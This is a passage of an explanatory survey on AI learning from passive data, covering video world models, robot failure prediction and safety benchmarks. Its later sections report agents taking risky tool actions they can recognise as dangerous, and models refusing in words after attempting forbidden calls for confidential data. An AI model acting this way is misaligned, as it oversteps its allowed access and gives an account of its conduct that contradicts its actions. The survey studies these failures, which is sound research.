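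Keeping the earlier reasoning probably makes such a large difference because an agent can't use the results of experiments it has lost track of. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people, even when they solved a game. In a separate set-up where it could run code, Astra wrote programs that modelled a game's rules and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. The experts in the five-variable systems did something similar, but Astra also had to work out the goal.

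These scores shouldn't be credited to passive learning, because we can't tell from them which stage of development taught Astra to explore. OpenAI describes it as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some reason to doubt that pretraining was enough. It reports that base models without step-by-step reasoning were still doing poorly in March 2026 on the foundation's first test, which requires no exploration.

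A developer could also train a model on thousands of artificial games made to resemble the test. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether on purpose or not. Google's Gemini 3 once used the puzzles' number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. To make such training harder, the foundation scores models on private games designed to differ from the public ones. It doesn't accuse OpenAI of training on lookalike games, but that can't be ruled out from the scores alone.

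The games are also forgiving. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. Some games have an undo button, and losing a life mainly wastes some moves. An agent can therefore try unknown actions just to see what they do and still get a perfect score. Doing the same on a disk that holds someone's only photographs could permanently erase them.

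## Do models trained on video predict what an untried action will do?

A terminal log contains every command and its result, but a video of someone clearing a table shows a cup move to a tray without listing the person's arm movements or grip force. Robot developers still want to train models on such videos because they are plentiful, while recordings of robots that include every movement are slow and expensive to make. The developers have to recover the missing actions or leave them until a later stage of training.

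### Recovering the actions

An inverse dynamics model predicts the action that belongs to an observed change, such as the arm movement between two frames. A developer can train one on a small set of recordings with known actions, use it to label a much larger set of videos, and then treat these as demonstrations for behaviour cloning. As Zhu explains, inverse dynamics models, policies and world models all describe parts of the same joint distribution over actions and observations. It follows that

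p(o′ | h, a) = p(o′ | h) · p(a | h, o′) / π_record(a | h)

The first factor on the right is what a model learns from video without actions. The second is the inverse dynamics model, and π_record is how often people in the record took the action in that situation. In principle, a developer can combine plain video prediction with an inverse dynamics model to predict the result of a particular action, though a confounder can still distort the prediction. But if nobody in the record took the action in that situation, π_record is zero and the formula gives no answer. The videos then contain no direct evidence about the action, however many there are.

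Latent actions can be learned from video without action labels. One network compresses the change between two successive frames into a short code, the latent action, and a second network has to produce the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code is too short to hold a whole picture, so training pushes it towards what changed, such as a hand moving left. Developers then need only a few labelled examples to match codes to motor commands. Genie learned latent actions from unlabelled video, and DreamDojo uses them to apply what it learned from human video to robots (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Happy Path*). A weakness of the method is that the code can also pick up changes that nobody caused on purpose, like a flickering lamp.

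### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, introduced information about actions only at the end of training. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of each clip hidden. The network had to predict its own internal encoding of the hidden parts instead of their pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

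They then froze this network and trained a smaller one on less than 62 hours of recordings from the robot dataset Droid. The smaller network receives the coded frames and the robot arm's position and movement, and predicts the code of the next frame. To act, the system gets a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of different sequences of movements, carries out the start of the one that should bring it closest to the goal, and plans again from the new camera image.

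With this system, Franka robot arms in two laboratories picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. Neither laboratory had contributed training data, and nobody had trained the model on these tasks or given it a reward. Since the 62 hours were also a fixed record, the model succeeded at closed-loop control after learning entirely from passive data.

However, the Droid recordings come from the same make of arm, so only the rooms and objects were new. People also supplied intermediate goals for the longer tasks. Robots in such datasets mostly grasp and move things, so the arms were attempting kinds of action that the recordings already included. The million hours of video probably helped the model recognise what the camera showed, but everything it learned about the effects of motor commands came from the 62 hours.

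### Robots that learn from human hands

Another approach treats people as an unusual kind of robot. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then apply behaviour cloning with robot demonstrations. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, added 14 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by people doing household tasks. Software tracked points on their hands and converted the tracks into the format of the robot's movements. The recordings therefore included actions, except for the grip. Estimating how far a hand was open was too difficult, so the model learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

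In each of four tests, only the human recordings showed the new situation:

| New situation | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new kinds of objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs into cartons by colour | 57% | 78% |

Kareer and colleagues describe this as nearly double the performance, which fits the results in the two unfamiliar homes better than those in the other tests. The human recordings helped only if the model had already trained on robot data from enough different scenes, tasks and robots. Without that pretraining, the network's internal codes for human and robot recordings were completely separate, and they overlapped more as the variety increased. The overlap may be why the transfer worked, though the two could also have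 increased together without one causing the other.

In the egg-sorting task, a robot trained without the human recordings could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it chose the cartons at random. The knowledge that carried over from the recordings was which carton each egg goes in. Learning this didn't require predicting what an unfamiliar movement would do, because the robot could already make the movements it needed.

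*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language-action models with world-action models, which predict future video as well as actions. It kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1 to 100 percent of about 1,850 hours. With all the human video, the error in predicting where a robot's wrist should move was 10 to 20 percent lower than with 1 percent of it. Predictions of how the wrist should turn and where the fingertips should be did not consistently improve, though these finer movements often determine whether a robot keeps hold of a cup. Yuan and colleagues suspect that human and robot hands differ too much and that the hand tracking is too imprecise.

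After further training on robot data, the share of simulated tasks completed rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for one kind of model and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for the other. With 240 trials per model, these gains amount to 13 and 14 more successes, and either gain alone could easily be chance. The variety of the human video seemed to matter more than the amount. Models trained on human video from a single source made errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as those trained on a similar amount from several sources. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of models also differed in their robot data, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

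### Why a record of successes lets a model ignore the action

Policies like these can do well by copying good movements. A planner that compares possible movements also needs to know which ones would fail, and robot datasets contain few failures, partly because developers filter them out. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the result optimism bias. They define it as the probability that a model's predicted video shows success when the action would really fail. They suggest thinking of the prediction as a product of two factors:

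p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) · p_residual(video | scene, action)

If nearly every recorded scene with a cup and a gripper ended with the cup in the air, the first factor strongly favours a lifted cup and can outweigh the evidence from an action that would drop the cup.

To measure this, Yang and colleagues changed successful robot actions in six ways, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early or overshooting the object. They tested 12 versions of leading models and found optimism bias in all of them. Larger models did not reliably follow actions better, and a realistic-looking video did not mean the model had followed the action. The exact rates are less certain, because the paper gives two figures for the bias of a model called Happy Horse in a pilot study, 35.7 percent in a table and 62.1 percent in the text.

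The benchmark also assumes that the changed actions fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, applied the same six kinds of change at five strengths and carried out the changed actions in simulation. On one set of tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 changed attempts still succeeded. Even at the highest strength, making an object slip during a carry caused only 5 failures in 56 attempts. The strengths may not match those in *MiraBench*, but a model that predicts success after a changed action is not always wrong.

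Xu and colleagues also prove that fitting a record of this kind doesn't require a model to take the action into account. Suppose that in every situation x, the people in the record always took the same action, π(x). Take any predictor f(x, a) that uses both the situation and the action, and define

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

This second predictor ignores the action, but it makes the same prediction as f for every entry in the record, so their training errors are equal. For instance, if the robot always closed its gripper fully, "this cup will rise" fits the record as well as "this cup will rise if the gripper closes fully". Only the rule that mentions the gripper implies anything about a weak grip.

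The proof shows that a model can fit the record while ignoring actions, not that it will. A network might learn about weak grips from other objects, and the result doesn't apply if the recorded actions varied within the same situation. It does suggest what data would help. Suppose the record contains two attempts from the same starting point, one successful and one not. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success, q, so its training loss on the pair is

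−log q − log(1 − q) ≥ 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39

with the minimum at q = ½. A predictor that gives the successful action 88 percent and the failing one 12 percent has a loss of only about 0.26. Every such pair therefore rewards the network for using the action.

### Training on failures that really happened

Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a method called CureWM. They changed the movements in successful demonstrations from a chosen moment onwards, then carried out the changed versions to see whether they failed. They then trained an existing model further on the original data and the changed attempts, both failed and successful. Most of their tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts actions, future images and a score for how well the task will go. They counted a score above 0.5 as a prediction of success.

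The table compares a model trained further on the original data alone with one trained further on both the original data and the new attempts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful action scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the new attempts came from the LIBERO-Goal tasks.

| Task set | Failing actions scored as successes | AUROC | Successful actions scored as failures |
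|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99% → 99% |

Before the new training, the model's scores on LIBERO-Goal were no use for predicting which actions would fail. Adding only 242 failures and 580 successes to 2,000 existing records made a large difference. However, the 30 percent comes from the best of four training runs, and the average was 38 percent. The model also raised more false alarms. It scored 68 percent of successful attempts with a tilted wrist as failures, up from 35 percent.

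A low rate of optimism means little by itself. On LIBERO-10, the model hardly ever scored a failing action as a success, but only because it scored almost everything as a failure. It would have passed a safety test that measured only optimism.

In another comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from a robot policy attempting the tasks, and another on 140 failures made by changing demonstrations. The average gap between the scores for successful and failing actions was 0.014 for the first model and 0.124 for the second. This supports the argument about matched pairs, since the policy's failures had no successful counterpart that began with the same movements. But the second model had an advantage because the test consisted of changed demonstrations.

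In a test with a real robot arm moving a cup, the researchers compared each predicted ending with photographs of a successful and a failed attempt. For 30 failing actions, a model trained further on successes alone predicted an ending closer to the successful photograph 27 times, compared with 10 times for CureWM. Three outside raters watched half of these predictions without knowing which model had made them, and judged that none of CureWM's 15 showed a success.

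### The gripper moves but the object stays put

Zhao and colleagues tracked points on objects and grippers in predicted videos and compared them with a simulator. This shows directly what a model predicts will happen to the object, which a single score can't do. They focused on grasps that were slightly off, so that the gripper pushed or tilted the object or let it slip. Their baseline was a still picture, which amounts to predicting that nothing moves.

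Five existing models did little or no better than the still picture at predicting where the object would go. The best had an error of 8.4 pixels, against 9.4 for the still picture, and two were slightly worse than it, including DreamDojo, which uses latent actions. Some were much better at predicting the gripper. Cosmos3 Nano's gripper error was 5.9 pixels, against 9.5 for the still picture. So it had learned fairly well how a command moves the robot, but not how the robot's movement affects the object.

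The most direct test of knowledge about actions used 100 pairs of attempts that began with the same image but continued with different movements. Zhao and colleagues compared the difference between the two predicted videos with the difference between the two recorded ones:

E = mean[((Î_B − Î_A) − (I_B − I_A))²]

Here I_A and I_B are the recorded videos, and Î_A and Î_B are the predicted ones. The still picture amounts to predicting that the choice of movement makes no difference, and its error was 6.1 (in thousandths). Cosmos3 Nano predicted different results for different movements, but its error was 7.4, so predicting no difference would have been more accurate.

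Further training on simulated attempts, nearly half of them failures, reduced this error to 4.2. It also reduced the object error by 28 percent overall and by 35 percent for objects absent from the new training data. Part of the improvement on the paired videos probably comes from drawing the robot better, because the measure covers the whole picture and the gripper error fell by more than half. For another model, DreamDojo, the method raised the object error from 9.6 to 11.6 pixels.

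The type of experience also mattered. A model trained only on successful holding was best at predicting objects in a firm grip. Replacing half of its training data with failed attempts, in which the gripper closed without securing the object, cut the prediction error for failed attempts by 18 percent but made predictions of successful holding slightly worse.

### Missing the detail that decides the outcome

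A model's prediction also has to reflect the details of the scene that determine the outcome. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave video models pairs of almost identical pictures that should lead to opposite outcomes, such as a box with slightly less or slightly more than half of its base over the edge of a table. The model continued each picture as a video, and two other AI models judged what the video showed. A pair counted as correct only if both videos had the right outcome.

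Flipping a coin for each picture's outcome would get 25 percent of the pairs right. The best of 11 models got 18.3 percent, averaged over real and simulated scenes, and no model got more than 5.3 percent of the simulated pairs. Scores can fall below chance because a model gets a pair wrong whenever it predicts the same outcome for both pictures. Among pairs with clear videos, the models did this 89 percent of the time in simulated scenes and 72 percent in real ones.

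Luo and colleagues then tested whether the models responded to the changes that affect the outcome. They moved an object in equal steps, only one of which crossed the tipping point. The video models changed their prediction about as often on the other steps as on that one. A vision-language model, which answered in text from the same pictures, changed its answer on 61 percent of the steps that crossed the tipping point and 15 percent of the others. The pictures therefore contained the necessary information, but the video models did not use it.

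The models had less trouble drawing the outcome than predicting it. When the prompt stated what would happen, the best model's score rose from 18.3 to 73.7 percent, although a single judge decided the second score, so the two are not strictly comparable. The vision-language model wasn't precise either. A newer one judged only 38 percent of pictures correctly when they were very close to the tipping point, but once it could write programs to measure the picture, it was over 99 percent accurate across the whole range.

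The Flip Test varies the starting scene and not the action, so it doesn't show whether a model can tell a gentle push from a hard one. A model could pass it and still ignore a robot's commands. The test is still relevant to acting, because an agent deciding whether to let go of a box needs to know both what letting go does and whether the table will support the box. As with other finished products, we can't credit the vision-language model's success to passive data alone.

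### Choosing between imagined actions

Planning depends on whether a model ranks the available actions correctly. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*. They trained small video models on simulated tasks and real robot videos in which an actor kicks a ball or pushes a block. The actor nearly always took a default action, and the researchers varied how often it did something else. A planner then used the model to predict the result of each possible action and picked one. The researchers measured the planner's regret, which is how much worse the chosen action's result was than the best action's, on a scale where the best choice scores 0 and a random choice scores 1.

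When a quarter of the clips showed actions other than the default, average regret was 0.13. It rose to 0.26 when 5 percent did and to 0.69 when only 0.5 percent did, which isn't much better than choosing at random. A mathematical bound helps explain this. If the planner always picks the action with the best predicted result, then

regret ≤ ε · ‖α\* − α‖

where ε is roughly the model's error on the recorded data. The weights α\* and α state how many times more often the best planner and the actual planner take each action than the recorded actor did. Suppose the actual planner picks the default and the best action is a different one. If that action makes up a quarter of the record, the second factor is a little over 2, and if it makes up one in 200 clips, the factor is about 14. For an action that never occurs, there is no limit. The bound also assumes that no confounder distorts the record.

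Evaluating more possible actions didn't make up for missing data. In one task, scoring 128 actions instead of 16 reduced regret at the middle level of coverage but had no effect at the lowest. Adding 300 new clips of the missing actions at the lowest level cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29.

In the same task, decisions based on more realistic videos were not reliably better. The 22 percent of decisions with the most accurate-looking videos had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. An estimate based on the bound was much better at identifying good decisions. The 22 percent selected using this estimate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. The estimate can be calculated from just the model's error and the contents of the record, so a planner could use it to decide when not to rely on its predictions.

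### How new were the actions?

Few of these tests involved an action that was absent from the training data. The robots that learned from human recordings used familiar movements in new places or for new purposes. Xu and colleagues mostly tested their model on kinds of mistakes it had trained on, but in one experiment they left out all examples of one kind and then tested the model on it. After training without weak grips, the model scored far fewer failures from weak grips as successes. On one group of tests, the share fell from 81 percent to 45 percent in one run and 19 percent in another. The model also scored far fewer failures from letting go too early as successes after training without them. It didn't improve in the same way for a tilted wrist, and on one group of tests the share of these failures scored as successes rose from 58 to 70 percent.

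Zhao and colleagues got a more encouraging result with simulated grasps. Their training data contained grasps in the wrong place, at the wrong angle and at the wrong time. A model trained only on wrong angles and wrong times had an object error of 5.4 pixels when tested on grasps in the wrong place. Models whose training included misplaced grasps did about equally well, with errors between 5.3 and 5.6 pixels. This is probably because all three mistakes lead to the same physical events. A badly placed grasp and a badly timed one can both knock an object over, so a model that has learned what a push does can predict the result of a new way of pushing. This wouldn't help with an action whose effects are unlike anything in the training data, and Zhao and colleagues predicted only 16 frames ahead.

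Better predictions didn't necessarily lead to better actions. With CureWM, the robot's average success rate on LIBERO was almost unchanged, at 96.6 percent compared with 96.8 percent without the new attempts. Using the improved scores to choose among several possible actions brought no clear benefit in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

In the same kitchen, training on failed grasps sometimes made the robot perform worse. One model became somewhat better at detecting failures, but it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23, down from 30. The same network predicts consequences and chooses actions, so training it on failed attempts also taught it to reproduce the failed movements. When Xu and colleagues stopped it from learning those movements, it again closed the door every time, but it still opened the drawer in just 20 of 30 attempts.

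## Do language models that can name a danger avoid it when they act?

Training on failed grasps made some robot models better at predicting failures but not at avoiding them. Language models can similarly fail to avoid dangers they can describe. The most direct evidence comes from the three tests by Tang and colleagues. A model judges a short description of a risky action, judges the full log of it, and then continues the task itself from just before the mistake.

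### 328 mistakes, tested three ways

Tang and colleagues took their cases from ToolEmu, an environment in which a language model simulates the tools, so nothing real can break. It has 144 tasks and 311 tools, including email, a command line and traffic lights. A group of agents attempted the tasks and produced 934 logs, and a language model judged that 524 of these contained risky actions. After removing near-duplicates and filtering the rest by hand, Tang and colleagues had 328 cases, and they made all three tests from each one.

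| Model | Called the description risky | Called the full log risky | Acted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
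| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Average | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

More capable models didn't have a smaller gap between how well they judged logs and how safely they acted. Tang and colleagues compared this gap with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The rank correlation was −0.06, where 0 means no relationship. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason step by step, tied for the best result on the logs but acted safely in only 15.6 percent of cases. However, with only nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect of capability. The models are also old by now, dating from 2023 to early 2025.

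### How much of the gap comes from the test

All 328 cases are risky, and the paper has no safe ones for comparison. A program that answered "yes" whenever someone asked about risk would pass the first two tests perfectly without knowing anything, so we can't tell how much of the 99 percent is knowledge and how much is a tendency to say yes. One reason to suspect such a tendency is that the small Llama 3.1 8B called 85.1 percent of the logs risky, while GPT-4, a much more capable model, called only 60.4 percent risky. The small model may just be quicker to call any log risky. Testing it on harmless logs, such as one of an agent that checks a browser cache before emptying it, would have shown whether it is.

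The third test has the opposite problem, because its pass mark is very strict. A language model scores each run from 0 to 3, and a run passes only with a 3, which requires that the agent's actions had almost no chance of causing harm. A run with a small chance of minor harm gets a 2 and fails. But the strict pass mark explains only part of the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.27. The 18.3 percent of its runs that passed contribute 0.183 × 3 = 0.55 to that average, which leaves 0.72 for the others, so at most 0.72 / 2 = 36 percent of runs can have scored 2. With a pass mark of 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed at most 54 percent of the time, still far below the 88.4 percent of logs that it called risky.

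The scores themselves are also uncertain. Tang and colleagues modelled their judge on ToolEmu's. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) put the ToolEmu judge's agreement with human raters at 0.478, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Tang and colleagues' choice of cases probably lowered the execution scores as well, because each case is one in which an agent had made a mistake. An agent that acts safely in nine situations out of ten would fail nearly every time if it were retested only on the situations it had got wrong, even though its knowledge hadn't changed. In the original runs, the judge found nothing risky in 410 of the 934 logs. The 13.3 percent therefore doesn't measure how often these agents act safely in ordinary use.

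Even so, a substantial gap remains within these cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 88.4 percent of the logs risky and failed to act safely in 81.7 percent of the same situations. So in at least 70.1 percent of the cases (88.4 + 81.7 − 100), the model called another agent's action risky but took some risk itself in the same position. It may not have been the same risk, because the judge considered everything the model did after the starting point.

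### A reminder and a second look

The agents in the third test had instructions to complete the task but none to be careful. Tang and colleagues then told them to look out for risks and to ask the user's permission before doing anything risky. The average share of safe runs across eight of the models rose from 14 to 45 percent. The share rose from 15.6 to 69.2 percent for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 4.9 to 16.5 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

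These instructions closely match the judge's rules, under which an agent fails if it takes a risky action without asking first. Some of the original failures may therefore have happened because the agents didn't know they were supposed to ask. A user who asks an agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title has given a clear order, and a human assistant might well have carried it out too.

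Tang and colleagues also had the same model check each proposed action for risk, using the agent's log, before the action went ahead. If the check flagged a risk, the agent received the criticism and proposed something else. In the full version, the model first rewrote the log as a short general description, since the models had been best at judging those. This raised the average share of safe runs to 69 percent, which is 24 percentage points more than with the safety instructions according to the paper's table of results, although its text gives the improvement as 28.2. One round of criticism gave most of the benefit.

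In one case, a user wanted GPT-4o-mini to email a record of recent trades to an accountant whose address was in a file containing three addresses. When the checker worked from the raw log, it flagged general privacy concerns and the wrong dates. The agent corrected the dates and sent the email without asking which address was right. When the checker worked from the general description, which included the fact that the agent had not asked for confirmation, it flagged the missing confirmation, and the agent asked the user to confirm the address.

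Because the agent and the checker are the same model, the improvement can't come from additional knowledge about danger. This is the best evidence in the paper that the models had relevant knowledge and weren't using it. The improvement could still be partly due to excessive suspicion, since a checker that objects to everything would also prevent every risky action. Tang and colleagues had a judge score how helpful the agents were, and the average rose from 0.72 to 1.18 with the checker (1 is unsatisfactory and 2 is good), so the agents didn't become safe by giving up. But all of these tasks were risky, so the scores don't show how often the checker would interrupt an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

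### Refusing in words after making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira looked for runs in which a model refused a request in its answer after using its tools to carry it out. They tested six models current in February 2026 as assistants in six fields, including finance, law and education. The tools were simulated and returned invented records. Most of the requests were for confidential data that the model should not have fetched, and some of these used known manipulation techniques. About a fifth of the 17,420 runs used legitimate requests, as a comparison.

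For each run x, they recorded whether the model refused in its final answer without revealing any private data, and whether it attempted a forbidden tool call. Their main measure combines the two:

GAP(x) = refused in the answer(x) AND attempted a forbidden call(x)

All six models did this even when their instructions included explicit safety rules. It happened 219 times under those rules, in about 5 percent of roughly 4,500 improper requests. Nearly half of the cases were in law, where the models often wrote about confidentiality but made the calls anyway.

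The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative than the number of such cases, because a model that never refuses can't have any, however unsafe it is. When the instructions encouraged the models to use their tools freely, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79 percent. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7 percent. With safety rules, the figures ranged from 1 percent for Claude to 31 percent for DeepSeek V3.2.

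The wording of the instructions had a large effect on what the models did. The table shows how often they made no forbidden call when faced with an improper request:

| Model | Neutral instructions | With safety rules | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
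| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A few sentences of instruction moved GPT-5.2 from 16 to 73 percent, although its knowledge was the same in both conditions. DeepSeek, the exception in the last column, made fewer calls of every kind when told to use its tools freely, and Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why.

Cartagena and Teixeira's main measure is less direct evidence of a knowing-doing gap than it seems, because they scored refusal in the final answer, after all the tool calls had ended. A model might recognise how sensitive the records were only after fetching them, and then refuse to pass them on, which is different from recognising the problem and fetching them anyway. They acknowledge that they can't always tell these cases apart. They argue that the call is itself the violation, since a real database would already have received the query. This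 is a good reason to count the run as unsafe, but it doesn't show what the model had recognised when it made the call.

A program detected the refusals by searching for word patterns such as "I cannot". A language model that checked a sample of the program's decisions agreed with 97.1 percent of them, and most of the disagreements were refusals the program had missed. The 219 cases are therefore more likely an undercount than an overcount. The detector for forbidden calls flagged 3.8 percent of runs on the legitimate requests. Its rate was zero for Claude and 14.2 percent for DeepSeek.

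In one run, Claude did recognize the danger before acting. In its written reasoning, it identified the request as an attempt at manipulation and resolved to follow proper security practice. It then tried to read four secret passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The controls did stop it in this run, but other runs had no such controls. Cartagena and Teixeira place 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs in the same category, in which the model acknowledges a risk and then acts anyway. They sorted the runs with a keyword search and warn that its error rate is unknown.

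Claude's lead in the table comes largely from not using tools. With neutral instructions, it made no calls in 74 percent of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided the forbidden ones only 11 to 24 percent of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude tends to avoid tools and doesn't have better judgement. This seems too harsh, because in four of the six fields any call to a data tool was forbidden, so making no call was the right response to an improper request. Leaving out the runs without calls leaves out those successes. The error rates on legitimate requests don't show whether Claude also avoids tools when it should use them, because a model that does nothing never sets off the detector.

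In some runs, software blocked the forbidden calls. The models attempted them about as often as they did without the block, though the experiment could not have detected a reduction smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. The answers contained less private data because the software had kept it from the models.

### Dangers in simulated homes

Tests of household robots often include safe tasks as well as hazardous ones. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave simulated robots 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones. It used GPT-4 as the planner in nine agent designs, which differ in how they present the scene to the model and turn its plans into actions. When the instruction described a hazardous task in detail, the most cautious design refused 10 percent of the time, and six of the nine almost never refused.

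The safe tasks helped Yin and colleagues to work out why some robots caused little harm. Let θ be the share of safe tasks that an agent completes, and α the probability that it recognises a hazard and deliberately fails. If the hazardous tasks are equally difficult, it should complete a share θ(1 − α) of those it doesn't refuse, so that

deliberate failures = θ − θ(1 − α) = θα

If an agent completes 70 percent of safe tasks and 50 percent of hazardous ones, the 20-point gap is an estimate of how often it deliberately fails hazardous tasks. By this estimate, refusals and deliberate failures together accounted for at most about a quarter of the hazardous tasks in any design. Bad planning accounted for more, so some of the robots were harmless mainly because they were incompetent.

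The agents refused more often when the instruction was more abstract. Yin and colleagues wrote each of 100 instructions at four levels of abstraction, from concrete (putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on) to general (causing harm to property). One design refused 19 percent of the most concrete versions and 48 percent of the most abstract. Tang and colleagues similarly found that models judge descriptions better than logs. But in Yin and colleagues' test, the abstract versions state the harm, while the concrete one requires the model to know that eggs can explode in a microwave. The agents could therefore have refused fewer concrete instructions because they failed to predict the consequence, not because they ignored it.

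Five of the nine designs refused nothing at any level of abstraction, even when the instruction was simply to cause harm. All nine used GPT-4, so the model itself can't be the reason. A design may leave its planner little opportunity to refuse, in which case a low refusal rate is weak evidence of what the model knows. *SafeMind* (2025) found much the same with agents based on GPT-4o. The existing designs still tended to obey hazardous instructions and differed mainly in whether they succeeded in carrying them out, while *SafeMind*'s own design refused far more often.

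Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4 inspect each step before the robots carried it out, much like the checker that Tang and colleagues used. It blocked some hazardous actions but also stopped the robots during many safe tasks, a problem that a test made up entirely of risky cases can't reveal. It hardly helped with long tasks, where the danger lay in forgetting to do something, such as turn off a stove.

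*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models recognise hazards with how well they handle them in the same scenes. Its 161 simulated household tasks contain 388 hazards, some of which appear only once the robot acts. For example, a robot that has to put an apple on a plate may open the cabinet and find that the plate is dirty. It passes only if it wipes the plate first. Lu and colleagues asked each model to name the hazards before planning, and separately measured what share it handled while acting. They did this with a general safety reminder, with an instruction to list the risks first, and with a list of the exact safety conditions to meet.

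| Model | Hazards named beforehand | Handled with a general reminder | Handled after listing risks | Handled with the conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 73.5% | 78.5% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 65.6% | 74.0% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 52.8% | 66.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 71.1% |

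These five commercial models show the opposite gap, since each handled a larger share of hazards after a general reminder than it had named. Of the 11 openly available models that Lu and colleagues also tested, five handled a smaller share than they had named, though four of those five completed fewer than 30 percent of the tasks. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the share handled counts only hazards that came up during the run. But the commercial models' result makes sense, because about three quarters of the hazards call for a precaution after an action, such as turning the stove off after cooking. Turning the stove off is a normal part of cooking, so a model that has learned from many descriptions of cooking may do it without identifying the fire risk. With just the general reminder, GPT-4o took 81.5 percent of the precautions that follow an action.

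GPT-4o took only 16.7 percent of the precautions that have to come before an action, such as moving an oil bottle away from the burner. People rarely write down that they moved a bottle, so imitation probably helps much less here, and the model has to notice the bottle for itself. Listing the risks first raised the share of precautions taken to 44.8 percent, but the share of tasks GPT-4o completed fell from 81.3 to 53.8 percent. The share it completed safely stayed at 33.8 percent.

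Lu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is recognising hazards, because the better models handled about 90 percent of them when given the safety conditions. That is plausible for these tasks, but the experiment doesn't prove it. A condition such as "the stove is turned off" makes turning off the stove part of the assignment, so the model no longer has to both notice the danger and decide whether it matters enough to act on.

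The ASIMOV benchmarks test judgement about physical danger without testing action, so a robot could answer every question correctly and still do something dangerous. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with methods for generating written rules for robots from examples of undesirable situations. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes the second version, which adds video and covers real injuries better. It also reports that models still have trouble keeping to a robot's physical limits, and that small or fast models usually do worse. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists some of the questions, which cover the most likely injury in a situation, whether an action makes it more or less likely, and how severe the injury would be afterwards. These questions usefully separate predicting a consequence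 from judging how bad it is.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

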